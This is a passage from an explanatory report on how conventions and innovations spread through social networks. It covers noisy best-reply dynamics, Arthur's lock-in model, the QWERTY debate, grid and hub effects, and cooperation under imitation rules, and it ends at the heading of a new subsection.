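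This difference matters a great deal on a network with hubs. But if everyone has ten neighbours, it only rescales β, because a β of 2.94 applied to shares is the same rule as a β of 0.294 applied to sums. The conflict over the random network must therefore have another cause.

That cause is the order in which the two proofs take their limits. Montanari and Saberi hold the network fixed while noise vanishes, then ask how the energy barrier depends on population size. Kreindler and Young hold the error rate fixed while the population grows. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 agents, hundreds adopt in the first round before any of their neighbours have, and by chance some of their neighbours soon see two or three adopters. As noise vanishes, the first adopters instead appear one at a time and nearly always switch back before anyone joins them.

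Can, van der Hofstad and Kumagai (2019), in *Glauber dynamics for Ising models on random regular graphs*, found that at a fixed noise level below a critical temperature, the bias determines whether a random regular network approaches its long-run distribution slowly or quickly. The time needed grows exponentially with the number of agents *n* when the bias is below a critical value, but above that value the population needs a number of individual revisions proportional to *n* log *n*, which amounts to log *n* rounds.

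For ten neighbours and α = 1, their condition puts the boundary between fast and slow spread at an initial error rate of about 2%. On the same network, the better strategy spreads fast at 5% and exponentially slowly at 1%. It also spreads fast at 3%, although Kreindler and Young's bound no longer applies there. Their bound has to allow for the least favourable arrangement of adopters, which a random network rarely produces.

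Spread can therefore be slow in practice wherever people err rarely enough. In *The spread of innovations in social networks*, Montanari and Saberi (2010) simulated small-world networks of 1,000 agents and found that waiting times rose steeply as long links became more common, even at moderate values of β. Which case applies to a real community depends on how often its members depart from the best reply, which laboratory experiments can measure.

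### Actual speed and lasting adoption

A particular network can be much faster than the upper limit for all networks. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, reports simulations on rings and square grids where each agent has four neighbours, α is 1 and the initial error rate is 1.8%. The innovation reached 99% of agents in under 25 rounds, while the formula 0.42/μ gives an upper limit of 48 rounds to reach half of them. An agent whose neighbours never adopted would take about 56 rounds on average to try the innovation, so most of the speed comes from agents following one another.

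Larger improvements spread much faster. On the grid, small improvements took many thousands of rounds to spread, while those with α above 1 took fewer than 20. Young used these times to estimate how fast a population could progress through a series of innovations, each starting when the last had spread. Averaging 1% growth per round required each innovation to be an improvement of at least 40%, and averaging 3% required at least 80%. He conjectures that institutions generally change in large jumps because a big improvement can overtake a series of small ones that have not yet become established. The percentages apply only to this grid and update rule.

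The bounds also don't guarantee that adoption lasts, because they cover only the time until the share of adopters first reaches its target. Raising the noise makes the population reach the target sooner but weakens the convention that follows. At an initial error rate of 30% with α = 1, a large well-mixed population settles at about 74% adopters, with individuals constantly switching in both directions. Young's stricter measure also requires adoption to last, and by that measure only intermediate noise gives fast results. With too much noise, the population never stays coordinated, and with too little, the innovation takes too long to start.

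How long adoption lasts also depends on the network. Arieli and colleagues prove that on large regular networks, the time for the share of adopters to fall from one level to a lower one, both below *p*, grows exponentially with the population. With α = 1 and ε = 5%, a fall from 80% to 60% would therefore take extremely long. On a star, the time stays bounded however many leaves there are. Even when every leaf has adopted, the hub returns to the old strategy about once in 360 revisions. If the hub then keeps the old strategy for three quarters of a round, more than half the leaves will have abandoned the innovation too.

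## Which convention forms first, and why it stays

So far in this report, a better strategy has had to displace an established convention. Often, though, several new strategies compete before any convention exists, as steam, electric and petrol engines did in the cars of the 1890s. If people gain by matching others, whichever strategy gets ahead early may stay ahead. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) worked out how chance can create such a lead. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, getting it published took six years and fourteen rewrites because it challenged economic orthodoxy so strongly.

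### How an early lead becomes permanent

Suppose two makes of planting machine, A and B, reach a farming region at the same time. Farmers replace their old equipment one by one, in random order, and keep what they buy. Half have wet fields, which suit A, and half have dry fields, which suit B. The make that suits a farmer's fields is worth 12 and the other is worth 7. Each earlier buyer of a make adds 2 to its value, because mechanics and spare parts become easier to find. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

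| Buyer | Fields | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 2 | Dry | 9 | 12 | B | 0 |
| 3 | Wet | 14 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | Wet | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | Wet | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | Dry | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |

The sixth farmer has dry fields but buys A, because A's lead of three buyers is worth 6 and B's better fit is worth only 5. From then on every farmer buys A, and each purchase lengthens the lead. If the next four farmers have dry, dry, dry and wet fields, A ends up with nine of the ten buyers, but B gets nine if the same ten farmers arrive in reverse order.

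The lead moves up or down by one with equal probability until one make is ahead by three, which takes nine purchases on average. If dry-field farmers preferred B by only 3 instead of 5, a lead of two would be enough for A, and A would win 60% of the time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for the odds when the groups are unequal. If 60% of farmers have wet fields and the values are as in the table, A wins 77% of the time, and B takes over in almost one region in four even though it suits only the minority.

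In Arthur's model, an observer who knows every farmer's preferences but not the order in which they buy can predict that one make will take the whole market, but not which one. If each purchase lowered a make's value instead, say by making its parts scarce, farmers would turn to the other make whenever one got too far ahead, and the market would split evenly.

Increasing returns can also favour the worse machine. Suppose every farmer has wet fields, but B gains 3 in value with each buyer while A still gains 2. The first farmer buys A, which is worth 12 against 7, and everyone else does the same. The twentieth buyer gets 50 from A but would have got 64 from B if the previous nineteen had bought B. Because nobody has bought B, it is still worth only 7, and a subsidy would have to exceed 43 to persuade the twentieth buyer to choose it. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such rivals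 in balance, such as road and rail, faces a similar difficulty, because small subsidies to the weaker one achieve nothing and large ones drive out the other.

The model depends on returns that keep rising. If a make's value levels off after a certain number of buyers, both makes can survive.

### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) recounts the standard example of lock-in, the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would jam less often, and Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival inventors were already building typewriters without typebars. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row of ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

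David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Typists could not easily relearn a layout, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. As evidence he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining a group of typists on the layout August Dvorak had patented in 1932 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

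*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. It drew on typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of early competition between keyboards. A summary on Yarchive of the case against Dvorak's layout traces most claims of its superiority to Dvorak himself, who held the patent and oversaw the Navy study as its chief expert on time and motion. The summary adds that a study by the GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, found little advantage in the layout.

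QWERTY could owe its dominance to early accidents and still be as good as its rivals. Kay used probability theory and search experiments in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) to support David and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances strongly shaped how the layout developed. Galbraith and Kay argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that the layout was deliberately and creatively designed.

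If retraining pays for itself in ten days, as the Navy reported, an employer should profit from retraining its own typists whatever other offices do. David argues that few firms want to pay for retraining because typists can take the skill to another employer. If the Navy's figure is inflated, however, keeping QWERTY may simply be cheaper. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that markets settle on inferior standards, though it still illustrates how a small early lead can grow. Arthur gives another example in which merit plays no part. Some early clocks, including Uccello's in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550.

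### Local beginnings on a grid

Arthur's farmers respond to the total number of earlier buyers, but in many cases only nearby users matter. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway if more connecting railways use it. Blume studied this kind of local influence on a square grid where agents can revise their choices and never make mistakes.

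If the risk-dominant strategy is a player's best reply whenever at least one of their four neighbours uses it, two adjacent adopters keep each other from switching back, and the strategy spreads to everyone.

On a square grid, a single adopter succeeds with probability 4/5, since it fails only if it revises before any of its four neighbours. An agent on a *d*-dimensional grid has 2*d* neighbours, so the probability is 2*d*/(2*d* + 1), which gives 2/3 on a line. If three adopters are far apart on the square grid, the strategy dies out only if all three fail, which happens with probability 1/125.

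If agents need two adopting neighbours, as in the rice village with the compensation fund, the machine can stop spreading once its users fill a rectangle. Blume proves that the population always reaches a state in which nobody wants to switch. By then, the machine users fill the grid, have disappeared, or occupy separate rectangles. At least two hand planters stand between rectangles in the same row, because a lone hand planter would have a machine user on each side and would adopt.

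With three strategies, a compromise can persist along a border. Blume analyses a game in which one strategy always has a payoff of 0. We can call this strategy hand planting and the other two a small machine and a large machine, with these payoffs.

| | Neighbour plants by hand | Neighbour has the small machine | Neighbour has the large machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants by hand** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
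| **Small machine** | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Large machine** | −3 | 0 | 3 |

Households stand in a line. A household whose left neighbour plants by hand and whose right neighbour uses a large machine earns 1 with the small machine and 0 with either of the other methods, so it chooses the small machine. Neither neighbour then wants to switch, so the border stays where it is.

Wider neighbourhoods make frozen borders less common. Blume shows that if each agent interacts with enough neighbours, any strategy with a threshold below one half can spread from a patch of limited size. If the threshold is just under 42% and each agent is linked to everyone within five steps, a disc of 636 adopters is enough, however large the population. That is 0.06% of a population of a million, whereas nearly 42% would have to adopt first if everyone interacted with everyone.

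Blume also lets agents respond partly to their neighbours and partly to the whole population. With a threshold of one third, a large enough patch of adopters still takes over if agents give the whole population less than a third of the weight. If only 10% have adopted at the start and agents give the whole population more than about 74% of the weight, the strategy dies out, even if the adopters form a solid patch.

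Once a patch is too large to shrink, the order in which agents revise no longer affects the final pattern. An adoption that is worthwhile in one order is worthwhile in any other, because the adopters it relies on will eventually be there. Among Arthur's farmers, the order of arrival decides the winner, but on Blume's grid the order of revision matters only while the patch is small enough to disappear.

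Once enough agents have adopted a strategy, it spreads faster if everyone interacts with everyone than if agents interact only with their neighbours on a grid. When everyone interacts, the strategy is already the best reply for all the remaining agents, so each adopts it at its first revision and keeps it. In a population of a million, the last agent revises after about 14 rounds. On a grid, the strategy has to spread outwards from the initial patch of adopters, and the time this takes grows with the length of the grid's side. Ellison found local interaction faster because he also counted the wait for enough mistakes to start the spread. When everyone interacts, that wait is usually far longer than the spread itself.

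### A thousand competing strategies

In *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, Becker (2020) simulated 1,000 agents who each start with a different strategy. The strategies' payoffs come from a distribution with many mediocre options and a few very good ones. Agents revise one at a time and usually choose the best reply, but one time in ten they make a mistake and copy a random neighbour. Even mistakes only spread strategies already in use, so a strategy that loses its last user never returns. A run ends when every agent is using a best reply, and in over 99% of runs everyone then shares one strategy.

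At the start no strategy is more popular than any other, so agents adopt the best one they can see. Popularity soon begins to matter. If two of an agent's neighbours use a strategy worth 3 and one uses a strategy worth 5, the agent chooses the worse strategy, because matching two neighbours yields 6 while matching one yields only 5.

| Network | Runs that end on the best strategy |
|---|---|
| Lattice | Over 99% |
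| Random, 20 links for everyone | About 70% |
| Most centralised, 20 links on average | About 15% |
| Complete | Nearly all |

When an agent on a lattice first uses the best strategy, its neighbours adopt the strategy before any rival becomes popular. Many of them are also neighbours of each other, so they soon form a cluster that spreads like Blume's patches. On a random network, an agent's neighbours have few contacts in common, so a good strategy is less likely to build up local support.

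Fifteen per cent is low, but choosing one of the thousand strategies at random would find the best one in only 0.1% of runs. The measure is also strict, because it counts settling on the second-best strategy as a failure. With Becker's distribution of payoffs, the best of a thousand strategies is typically about 24 times as good as the median one, and the second-best about 19 times as good.

Centralised networks do worse because many agents can see what a hub uses. They may adopt the hub's strategy before a better one reaches them, and its popularity then makes it hard to displace. Becker found that strategies which started with well-connected agents won more often than the number of such agents would suggest. Winners that started with poorly connected agents had higher payoffs on average, since they needed them to overcome their disadvantage. In centralised networks, the best strategy also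 tended to win only when its payoff was especially high.

Dense networks, like hubs, speed up agreement, and they do so without lowering the quality of the strategy chosen. In a complete network everyone can compare all thousand strategies before any of them is popular, so everyone picks the best, and the population agrees after little more than one revision per agent. However, extra links help little until each agent is linked to more than about half of the others, which is realistic for a committee but not for a country. The result also assumes that agents know what a strategy is worth as soon as they see it. When they have to try a strategy to find out, many links can make them agree too early.

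Becker suggests that industries should collect and compare the available options before a convention forms, which would give everyone the view that agents have in a complete network. But standards bodies often form only after one option has become popular.

Centralisation does more damage when more strategies compete. With ten, the most centralised networks settle on the best strategy in just under 80% of runs. With two, they do so in about 96%, compared with 99% for the least centralised networks. The gap is small because each of the two strategies starts with roughly the same number of hubs.

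### How many ways a population can get stuck

*Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025) counts the equilibria of small networks, meaning the states in which no agent would switch strategies. The study checked every possible state of networks with 30 agents, two strategies and an average of four links per agent.

They also calculated the number for a line of hubs, which shows how large it can become. Suppose ten village heads stand in a line, each linked to the heads next to them and to five followers, or six for the heads at the two ends. The machine is an agent's best reply when more than a third of the agent's neighbours have it.

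A follower's only neighbour is the head, so followers do what their head does. If all of a head's followers have the machine, the head keeps it even when both neighbouring heads plant by hand, because five of its seven neighbours have the machine. If the followers all plant by hand, so does the head, since at most two of its seven neighbours have the machine. A head and its followers can therefore keep either strategy whatever the other heads do, and the 62 people have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equilibria. Without the followers, the line has only two equilibria, in which either everyone has the machine or everyone plants by hand.

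In the 30-agent networks, the number of equilibria fell when more of an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, and when links were concentrated on a few hubs. Xia and colleagues described both effects using the average path length, the average number of links separating two agents. Populations had the most equilibria at intermediate path lengths.

Longer paths also made populations slower to settle. Suppose five agents in a line use A, B, A, B and A, and one neighbour using A is enough to make A the best reply. The middle agent may revise first and switch to B because both its neighbours use B, then switch back once they have adopted A. Such reversals are less common in networks with hubs, where most agents only need to follow a hub.

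Xia and colleagues found the same relation when they simulated the game on 20 real networks, including groups of friends, company employees, villagers and bison. The correlation between path length and settling time was 0.87. These networks had only 16 to 39 members, but the finding agrees with Blume's result that well-mixed populations settle quickly, and with Becker's result that hubs speed up agreement. The simulations don't show whether populations choose the better convention, because the two conventions gave players equal payoffs once everyone followed them.

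A population split between two strategies can sometimes settle on one without anyone making a mistake. In some equilibria where both strategies survived, adding a single link to the network was enough to bring everyone to the same strategy.

### What changes if people keep experimenting

Becker kept agents from trying strategies that nobody uses, so that the first convention would be permanent. If agents could try unused strategies, the population could eventually leave any convention. The first convention would probably still be much the same, since it often forms before such experiments have had time to spread. Becker's results were also similar when agents made no mistakes.

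How long the first convention lasts would depend on the network. On Blume's grid, rare experiments by individual players can eventually undo many of the frozen patterns, whereas on a complete network many players must experiment at almost the same time to displace the convention. Players in dense networks are therefore good at choosing among strategies available from the start, but they can be very slow to adopt a better one invented later.

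The number of possible strategies also matters. Kreindler and Young proved that a sufficiently better strategy spreads quickly on any network if agents with no adopting neighbours try it in at least 5% of their decisions. If agents divide that 5% evenly among 999 unused strategies, they try the best one only about once in 20,000 decisions. Experimentation is much more effective if people have some idea which alternatives are promising.

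Arthur's lock-in persists even if farmers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose 5% of farmers buy the less valuable make by mistake. Once A leads by ten buyers, the chance that its lead ever falls back to two, where dry-field farmers would prefer B again, is less than one in ten billion. The lead is secure because farmers never replace their machines and A's value keeps rising. If machines wore out and only current users added to a make's value, the lead could not grow beyond the number of farmers. Repeated mistakes could then eventually overturn it, though this might take an extremely long time in a large region.

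## Copying by success, where no energy function exists

Suppose each pair of neighbouring households in the rice village shares a ditch. Digging it out lowers a household's payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. A household that responds to its neighbours' choices compares its payoffs from digging and from staying idle. Staying idle gives it 1 more per ditch whatever the neighbours do, so under the logit response it digs only by mistake.

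A household that copies successful neighbours may start digging anyway. Suppose the village lies on a square grid, with a straight border between diggers and idlers. A digger at the border has three digging neighbours and earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. The idler across from it has one digging neighbour and earns 3. If the idler copies the digger because 5 is more than 3, its own earnings fall from 3 to −1, since it now pays for four ditches and still has only one neighbour who digs.

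This game is a prisoner's dilemma, with digging as cooperation and idling as defection. Each player earns more by defecting, yet two cooperators earn more than two defectors. The game has a potential, which rises by 4 whenever a household with four ditches stops digging. Agents who reply to their neighbours tend to raise this potential, but the household that copied the digger lowered it. The potential therefore can't predict where a population of imitators will end up.

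Detailed balance, the equal traffic in both directions between states that produces the Gibbs distribution, usually fails too. As in the voter model, a population of imitators can enter a unanimous state but never leave it. If agents occasionally experimented with other strategies, the population could leave, but the traffic would generally still be unequal. A steady long-run distribution may still exist, because detailed balance is sufficient but not necessary for one (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2009, *New perspectives in the equilibrium statistical mechanics approach*). There is no general formula for that distribution, so researchers simulate the population or use approximations. The pair approximation, which is more accurate than the mean-field one, tracks how often linked agents use the same strategy and treats agents further apart as unrelated.

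### Following the majority, then comparing results

Kalyan Chatterjee and Susan Xu modelled the spread of a technology among agents who see only their immediate neighbours and remember nothing. *On the One Dimensional Critical "Learning from Neighbours" Model* (Bandyopadhyay, Roy and Sarkar, 2009) describes the rule, in which every agent's technology succeeds or fails with a fixed probability in each round. An agent who succeeds keeps its technology. An agent who fails compares the two technologies' success rates among itself and its neighbours, and switches if the other did better.

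Chatterjee and Xu proved that on an infinite line the better technology takes over. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time and its rival 60%. At the border between a block of its users and a block of its rival's users, the better technology gains an agent if it succeeds and its rival fails, with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. It loses one with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The border therefore moves in its favour by an average of one agent every five rounds. A long enough block of agents using the better technology will almost certainly keep growing, and a random starting arrangement on an infinite line contains such blocks.

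Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that if both technologies are equally good, the line still ends in agreement, and a sufficiently rare technology has a higher chance of winning than its initial share. In the voter model, that chance equals the initial share. The difference arises because people compare success rates instead of numbers. Suppose both technologies succeed half the time and Ann is the only user of hers. If she succeeds, her technology has a perfect record, and each of her two neighbours who fails will adopt it. If she fails, she gives it up when at least one neighbour succeeds. Averaged over all rounds in which she is the only user, her technology gains 0.5 users and loses 0.375 per round, a net gain of an eighth of a user. The proof does not extend to grids, where Bandyopadhyay and colleagues could not even establish that the better technology always wins.

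Chatterjee and Xu's work inspired a model in which agents also face pressure to conform. In *Models of competitive learning*, Mehta and Luck place agents on a square grid and repeat two steps.

1. Each agent adopts the strategy of the majority of its four neighbours, or tosses a coin if they are evenly split.
2. Each agent's strategy succeeds or fails at random. If the other strategy had a higher success rate among the agent's neighbours than its own did, the agent switches with probability ε.

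An agent whose neighbours all use the same strategy has nothing to compare, so only agents at the borders of patches can change. Suppose an agent shares its strategy with three of its four neighbours, and both strategies succeed half the time. The agent will want to switch if the fourth neighbour succeeds and at least one of the three fails, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³), or 44%. The second step therefore often undoes the first.

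When the two strategies are equally good, the balance between the steps depends on *p*, their common success rate. If nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails, agents have little to compare, and conformity leads to consensus. For *p* between 0.56 and 0.70, the population stays in a shifting mixture of both strategies. An agent in a three-to-one majority is most likely to leave it at *p* = 0.63, the middle of this range. Mean-field theory does not predict the mixed phase. The pair approximation does, but makes it too wide, from 0.48 to 0.83.

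Bhat and Mehta (2011) found in *The dynamics of competitive learning* that the time to consensus grows exponentially as *p* falls. At very low *p*, the grid can get stuck in stripes. An agent on a straight border has three neighbours on its own side, so the majority step doesn't change it, and the comparison step hardly ever finds a success to copy.

These results do not hold when the order of revision changes. Bhat and Mehta tried all four combinations of two orders: agents revising one at a time, each seeing the changes made before its turn, and all agents revising at once.

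| Majority step | Comparison step | Consensus | Shifting mixture | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | One at a time | *p* below 0.56 or above 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.70 | Never |
| All at once | All at once | Below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.57 | Above 0.57 |
| All at once | One at a time | Below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.69 | Above 0.69 |
| One at a time | All at once | Always | Never | Never |

In the checkerboard pattern, every agent differs from all its neighbours. Bhat and Mehta interpret it as the coexistence of two successful technologies, and compare it with firms whose innovations are very different from those of neighbouring competitors. The comparison is strained, since a perfect checkerboard persists only because the majority step makes every agent switch technology simultaneously in every round.

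The strategy that succeeds more often generally wins, but a worse one can take over if its users rarely switch. The parameter ε is the probability that an agent switches when the comparison goes against its strategy. Bhat and Mehta interpret it as memory, because an agent with a small ε seldom acts on the latest results, as if it gave weight to earlier ones. In one set of simulations, the better strategy succeeded 70% of the time and its users had an ε of 0.7–0.8. A strategy with a much lower success rate could still take over if its users' ε was close to zero. Bhat and Mehta conclude that a good memory can compensate for an inferior strategy. But agents in this model store no past results, so a small ε could equally describe stubbornness, and slow switchers have the same advantage in the voter model. Even a slight reluctance to switch changes the phases. When agents revise one at a time,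 the shifting mixture disappears once ε drops below 0.98.

Mehta and Luck also let agents learn from failure among neighbours who share their strategy. If all four neighbours use the agent's strategy and fewer than two of them succeed, the agent and all four neighbours switch to the other strategy together, so unanimity is no longer absorbing. One strategy keeps a lasting majority only if *p* is above 0.873, which makes such joint failures rarer than about one in 130. If *p* is below 0.136, nearly every group switches at every step, and the majority keeps alternating between the two strategies.

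### Persuading the neighbour who is easiest to persuade

In the models so far, chance or a fixed order determines who revises next. In *A Diffusive Strategic Dynamics for Social Systems*, Agliari, Burioni and Contucci (2008) let the agents determine this. Their example is a market with two phone companies, where calls within a company are cheaper. A customer who has just switched companies wants friends to use the new one too, and does best to approach a friend whose own friends mostly use it already.

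This model uses the energy of the Ising model without bias, with an interaction strength *J* that measures how much linked agents gain by matching. Suppose Ann was the last to switch. The next agent to switch is one of her neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to that neighbour's probability of switching under the logit rule. If her three neighbours would switch with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, which sum to 1.25, they are chosen with probabilities 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. The chosen neighbour always switches, and one of its neighbours is then chosen in the same way.

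This rule is an odd model of persuasion in two ways. At every step it picks one of Ann's neighbours to side with her, even if all of them are very reluctant, and it may pick one who already agrees. Agliari and colleagues checked a version in which she can select only neighbours who disagree, and their main result was the same.

Detailed balance fails because the next change depends on who switched last as well as on who uses which company. The population still settles down. In a simulated network of 6,000 agents with an average of 30 links each, the leading company's long-run share of customers was the same whether all agents started with the same company or with randomly chosen ones.

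If agents revise in random order on a randomly linked network, one company gains a lasting lead once the interaction strength *J* exceeds about 1 divided by the average number of links, or 0.11 for nine links. Surprisingly, the critical value was clearly lower with strategic persuasion, both on this network and on small-world and hub-dominated ones. The logit rule depends only on *J* divided by the temperature, so a lower critical *J* is equivalent to a higher critical temperature. For the phone companies, a smaller price difference is enough to tip the market.

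Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2009) followed up in *Effective interactions in group competition with strategic diffusive dynamics* by looking for an ordinary equilibrium model with the same long-run behaviour. Each term of the Ising energy multiplies the choices of two linked agents, but terms in other models can multiply the choices of three agents, or of any number *p*. (This *p* is unrelated to the success rate above.) The size of the energy grows as *m* to the power *p*, where *m* is the lead of one company over the other. In the simulations of strategic persuasion, the exponent was about 2.15, and an equilibrium model with *p* = 2.15 also gave roughly the right critical temperature.

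The value 2.15 is an effective number of agents per interaction, slightly more than a pair because Ann takes her neighbours' neighbours into account. The match is a useful summary of the simulations, but nobody derived it from the persuasion rule. The size of the shift is also unclear, because the follow-up gives it as a few per cent in the introduction, but its formula gives a factor of about 1.4 for agents with ten links. The direction of the shift is the same across the networks and both versions of the selection rule, but it depends on persuasion passing from neighbour to neighbour. If agents revise in random order under the logit rule, the Gibbs distribution and the usual critical point return.

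### Cooperators in clusters

Martin Nowak and Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a grid in the early 1990s. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned *b* > 1 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. In each round, every player copied the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Although defecting against a cooperator earned more than cooperating, cooperators survived in clusters, where they mostly met one another.

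Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, made the copying noisy. A random agent X picks a random neighbour Y and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*E*(Y) − *E*(X)) / *K*)),

where *E* is the total payoff of each and *K* is the noise level. Physicists call this the Fermi rule, because the same formula describes how electrons fill energy levels. It has the same shape as the logit response, but it compares what two agents actually earned instead of what one agent could earn from two strategies.

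Suppose *b* is 1.2, *K* is 0.1, and everyone cooperates except one defector. Agents also play against themselves in this model, which gives each cooperator an extra 1. The defector earns 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. A cooperator next to it earns 3 + 1 = 4, so if it compares itself with the defector, it copies the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−8)), or 99.97%. This lowers the original defector's payoff, because the two adjacent defectors each have only three cooperating neighbours and earn 3.6. The cooperators around them still earn 4, so a defector that compares itself with one of these switches to cooperating with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or 98%.

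At *K* = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke found that everyone ends up cooperating if *b* is below 1.27 and defecting if it is above 1.66. Between these values the two strategies coexist. At *K* = 0.1, cooperators last until *b* reaches 1.85, and at *b* = 1.4 they make up about half the population. Close to the upper limit, cooperators survive only in small scattered colonies that drift, merge, split and sometimes vanish.

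The cooperators get ahead here partly because each player also plays against itself. Without that game, the cooperators around the two defectors would earn 3 instead of 4, and the defectors would stay ahead. Even in a well-mixed population, where clusters cannot form, a rare cooperator would earn 1 from itself while almost every defector earned nothing. The simulations therefore make cooperation look more dependent on the network than it is.

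Cooperators and defectors can still coexist when agents revise their strategies one at a time instead of simultaneously, but the range of *b* that allows this depends on the rule. If each agent has eight neighbours and always copies the top earner, cooperators can advance along straight borders even for *b* between 1.8 and 2. Noise makes the borders ragged. With eight neighbours and the Fermi rule, cooperators died out before *b* reached 1.4 at all three noise levels that Szabó and Tőke tried.

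### Hubs and the way agents count their earnings

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco argued that networks with hubs help cooperation much more than grids do. *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, by Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, cites work in which hub-dominated networks sustain cooperation at unexpectedly high temptation to defect. A star network shows how this can happen.

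Suppose a hub has 100 leaves, *b* is 1.5, and agents copy only neighbours who earned more. If the hub and two leaves cooperate, the hub earns 2, more than the 1.5 of each defecting leaf. The defecting leaves start copying the hub, which raises its earnings further, until everyone cooperates. If a cooperator loses 0.1 to each defector it meets, the hub needs eleven cooperating leaves instead of two. Leaves also copy a defecting hub, but then it has no cooperators to exploit. In a larger network, it may then copy a cooperating hub.

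The argument depends on agents comparing total payoffs. If they compared average payoffs per link, a cooperating hub could never earn more than 1, while a defecting leaf attached to it would earn 1.5. One defecting leaf would then be enough to end cooperation on the whole star. The advantage of hubs therefore applies where many partners make a person visibly richer and others judge success by total wealth.

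Floría and colleagues also study a population in which every agent is linked to two rival hubs, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The population never settles on one strategy, because each agent can always copy either hub. Its long-run distribution is unique, but no energy function describes it. When the agents are also linked to one another, simulations show a phase transition at a critical level of temptation to defect. Mean-field theory predicts no transition, because it cannot represent the clusters in which cooperators support one another.

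### The benefit-to-cost rule

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki, Christoph Hauert, Erez Lieberman and Martin Nowak proposed a simple condition for cooperation. A cooperator pays a cost *c* for each neighbour, who receives a benefit *b*, as with the ditches. In each step, a random agent gives up its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, with a probability proportional to the neighbour's success. Biologists call this death-birth updating, since one individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place. The network favours cooperation if

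*b*/*c* > *k*,

where *k* is the number of neighbours. "Favours" means that a single cooperator takes over a population of *N* agents with probability above 1/*N*, the value for a strategy that has no effect on payoffs.

The rule holds for large populations in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and selection is weak, meaning that payoffs influence copying only slightly. The ditches have a ratio of 3, so digging meets the condition on a ring, where *k* is 2, but not on a grid, where *k* is 4. The diggers at the start of the section could advance on a grid because their border was straight and the idlers responded strongly to the difference in earnings.

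Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule with a pair approximation, and *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proves it rigorously. Under weak selection the process is almost a voter model, so the proof can treat payoffs as a small perturbation of that model and use coalescing random walks to trace strategies back to their origins.

The condition is very sensitive to the update rule. If the revising agent can also keep its own strategy, in proportion to its own success, the ratio must exceed *k* + 2. Under birth-death updating, a successful agent is selected first and imposes its strategy on a random neighbour, and cooperation is never favoured. One explanation is that a cooperator then helps the same neighbours that can overwrite its strategy. Under death-birth updating, it competes for a vacant place with agents two links away, and most of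 its help goes to others.

Real populations may mix death-birth and birth-death steps. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Zukewich and colleagues that the condition becomes *b*/*c* > *k*/δ when a share δ of the steps are death-birth. With four neighbours, the benefit must exceed 4 times the cost if all steps are death-birth, 8 times if half are, and 40 times if one in ten is.

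According to *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019), Ohtsuki and Nowak found that comparing oneself with one random neighbour, as agents do under the Fermi rule, leads to the same equation for the share of cooperators as birth-death updating. Under weak selection, a network on which everyone has the same number of neighbours therefore doesn't help cooperators if agents copy by the Fermi rule. Cooperators survived under that rule in Szabó and Tőke's model because selection was strong and each earned a bonus from playing against itself.

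If strategies don't affect payoffs, death-birth updating is the voter model, in which a strategy held only by the hub of a star with 100 leaves takes over half the time. If one step in ten is a birth-death step instead, a formula from Brewster and colleagues gives 7.6%. They also prove that with an equal mixture of the two kinds of step, a neutral strategy starting at any single node takes over with probability 1/*N* on any network of *N* nodes, so the hub no longer has an advantage.

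## Learning which of several options is better

Suppose the thirty households are again considering the new variety of seed, and can judge its yield only from their own and their neighbours' harvests. Everyone already knows what the old seed yields, so a household that sows it learns nothing new. Even if the new seed is better, the village may give it up after a few bad harvests. It will then never discover the mistake, because nobody will be sowing the new seed. Arthur's farmers, by contrast, were locked in even though they knew what each machine was worth.

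Researchers measure how quickly such populations agree or improve (speed), how good their final choice is (accuracy), and how many different options their members are trying at one time (diversity). A network that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

### Neighbours who see each other's results

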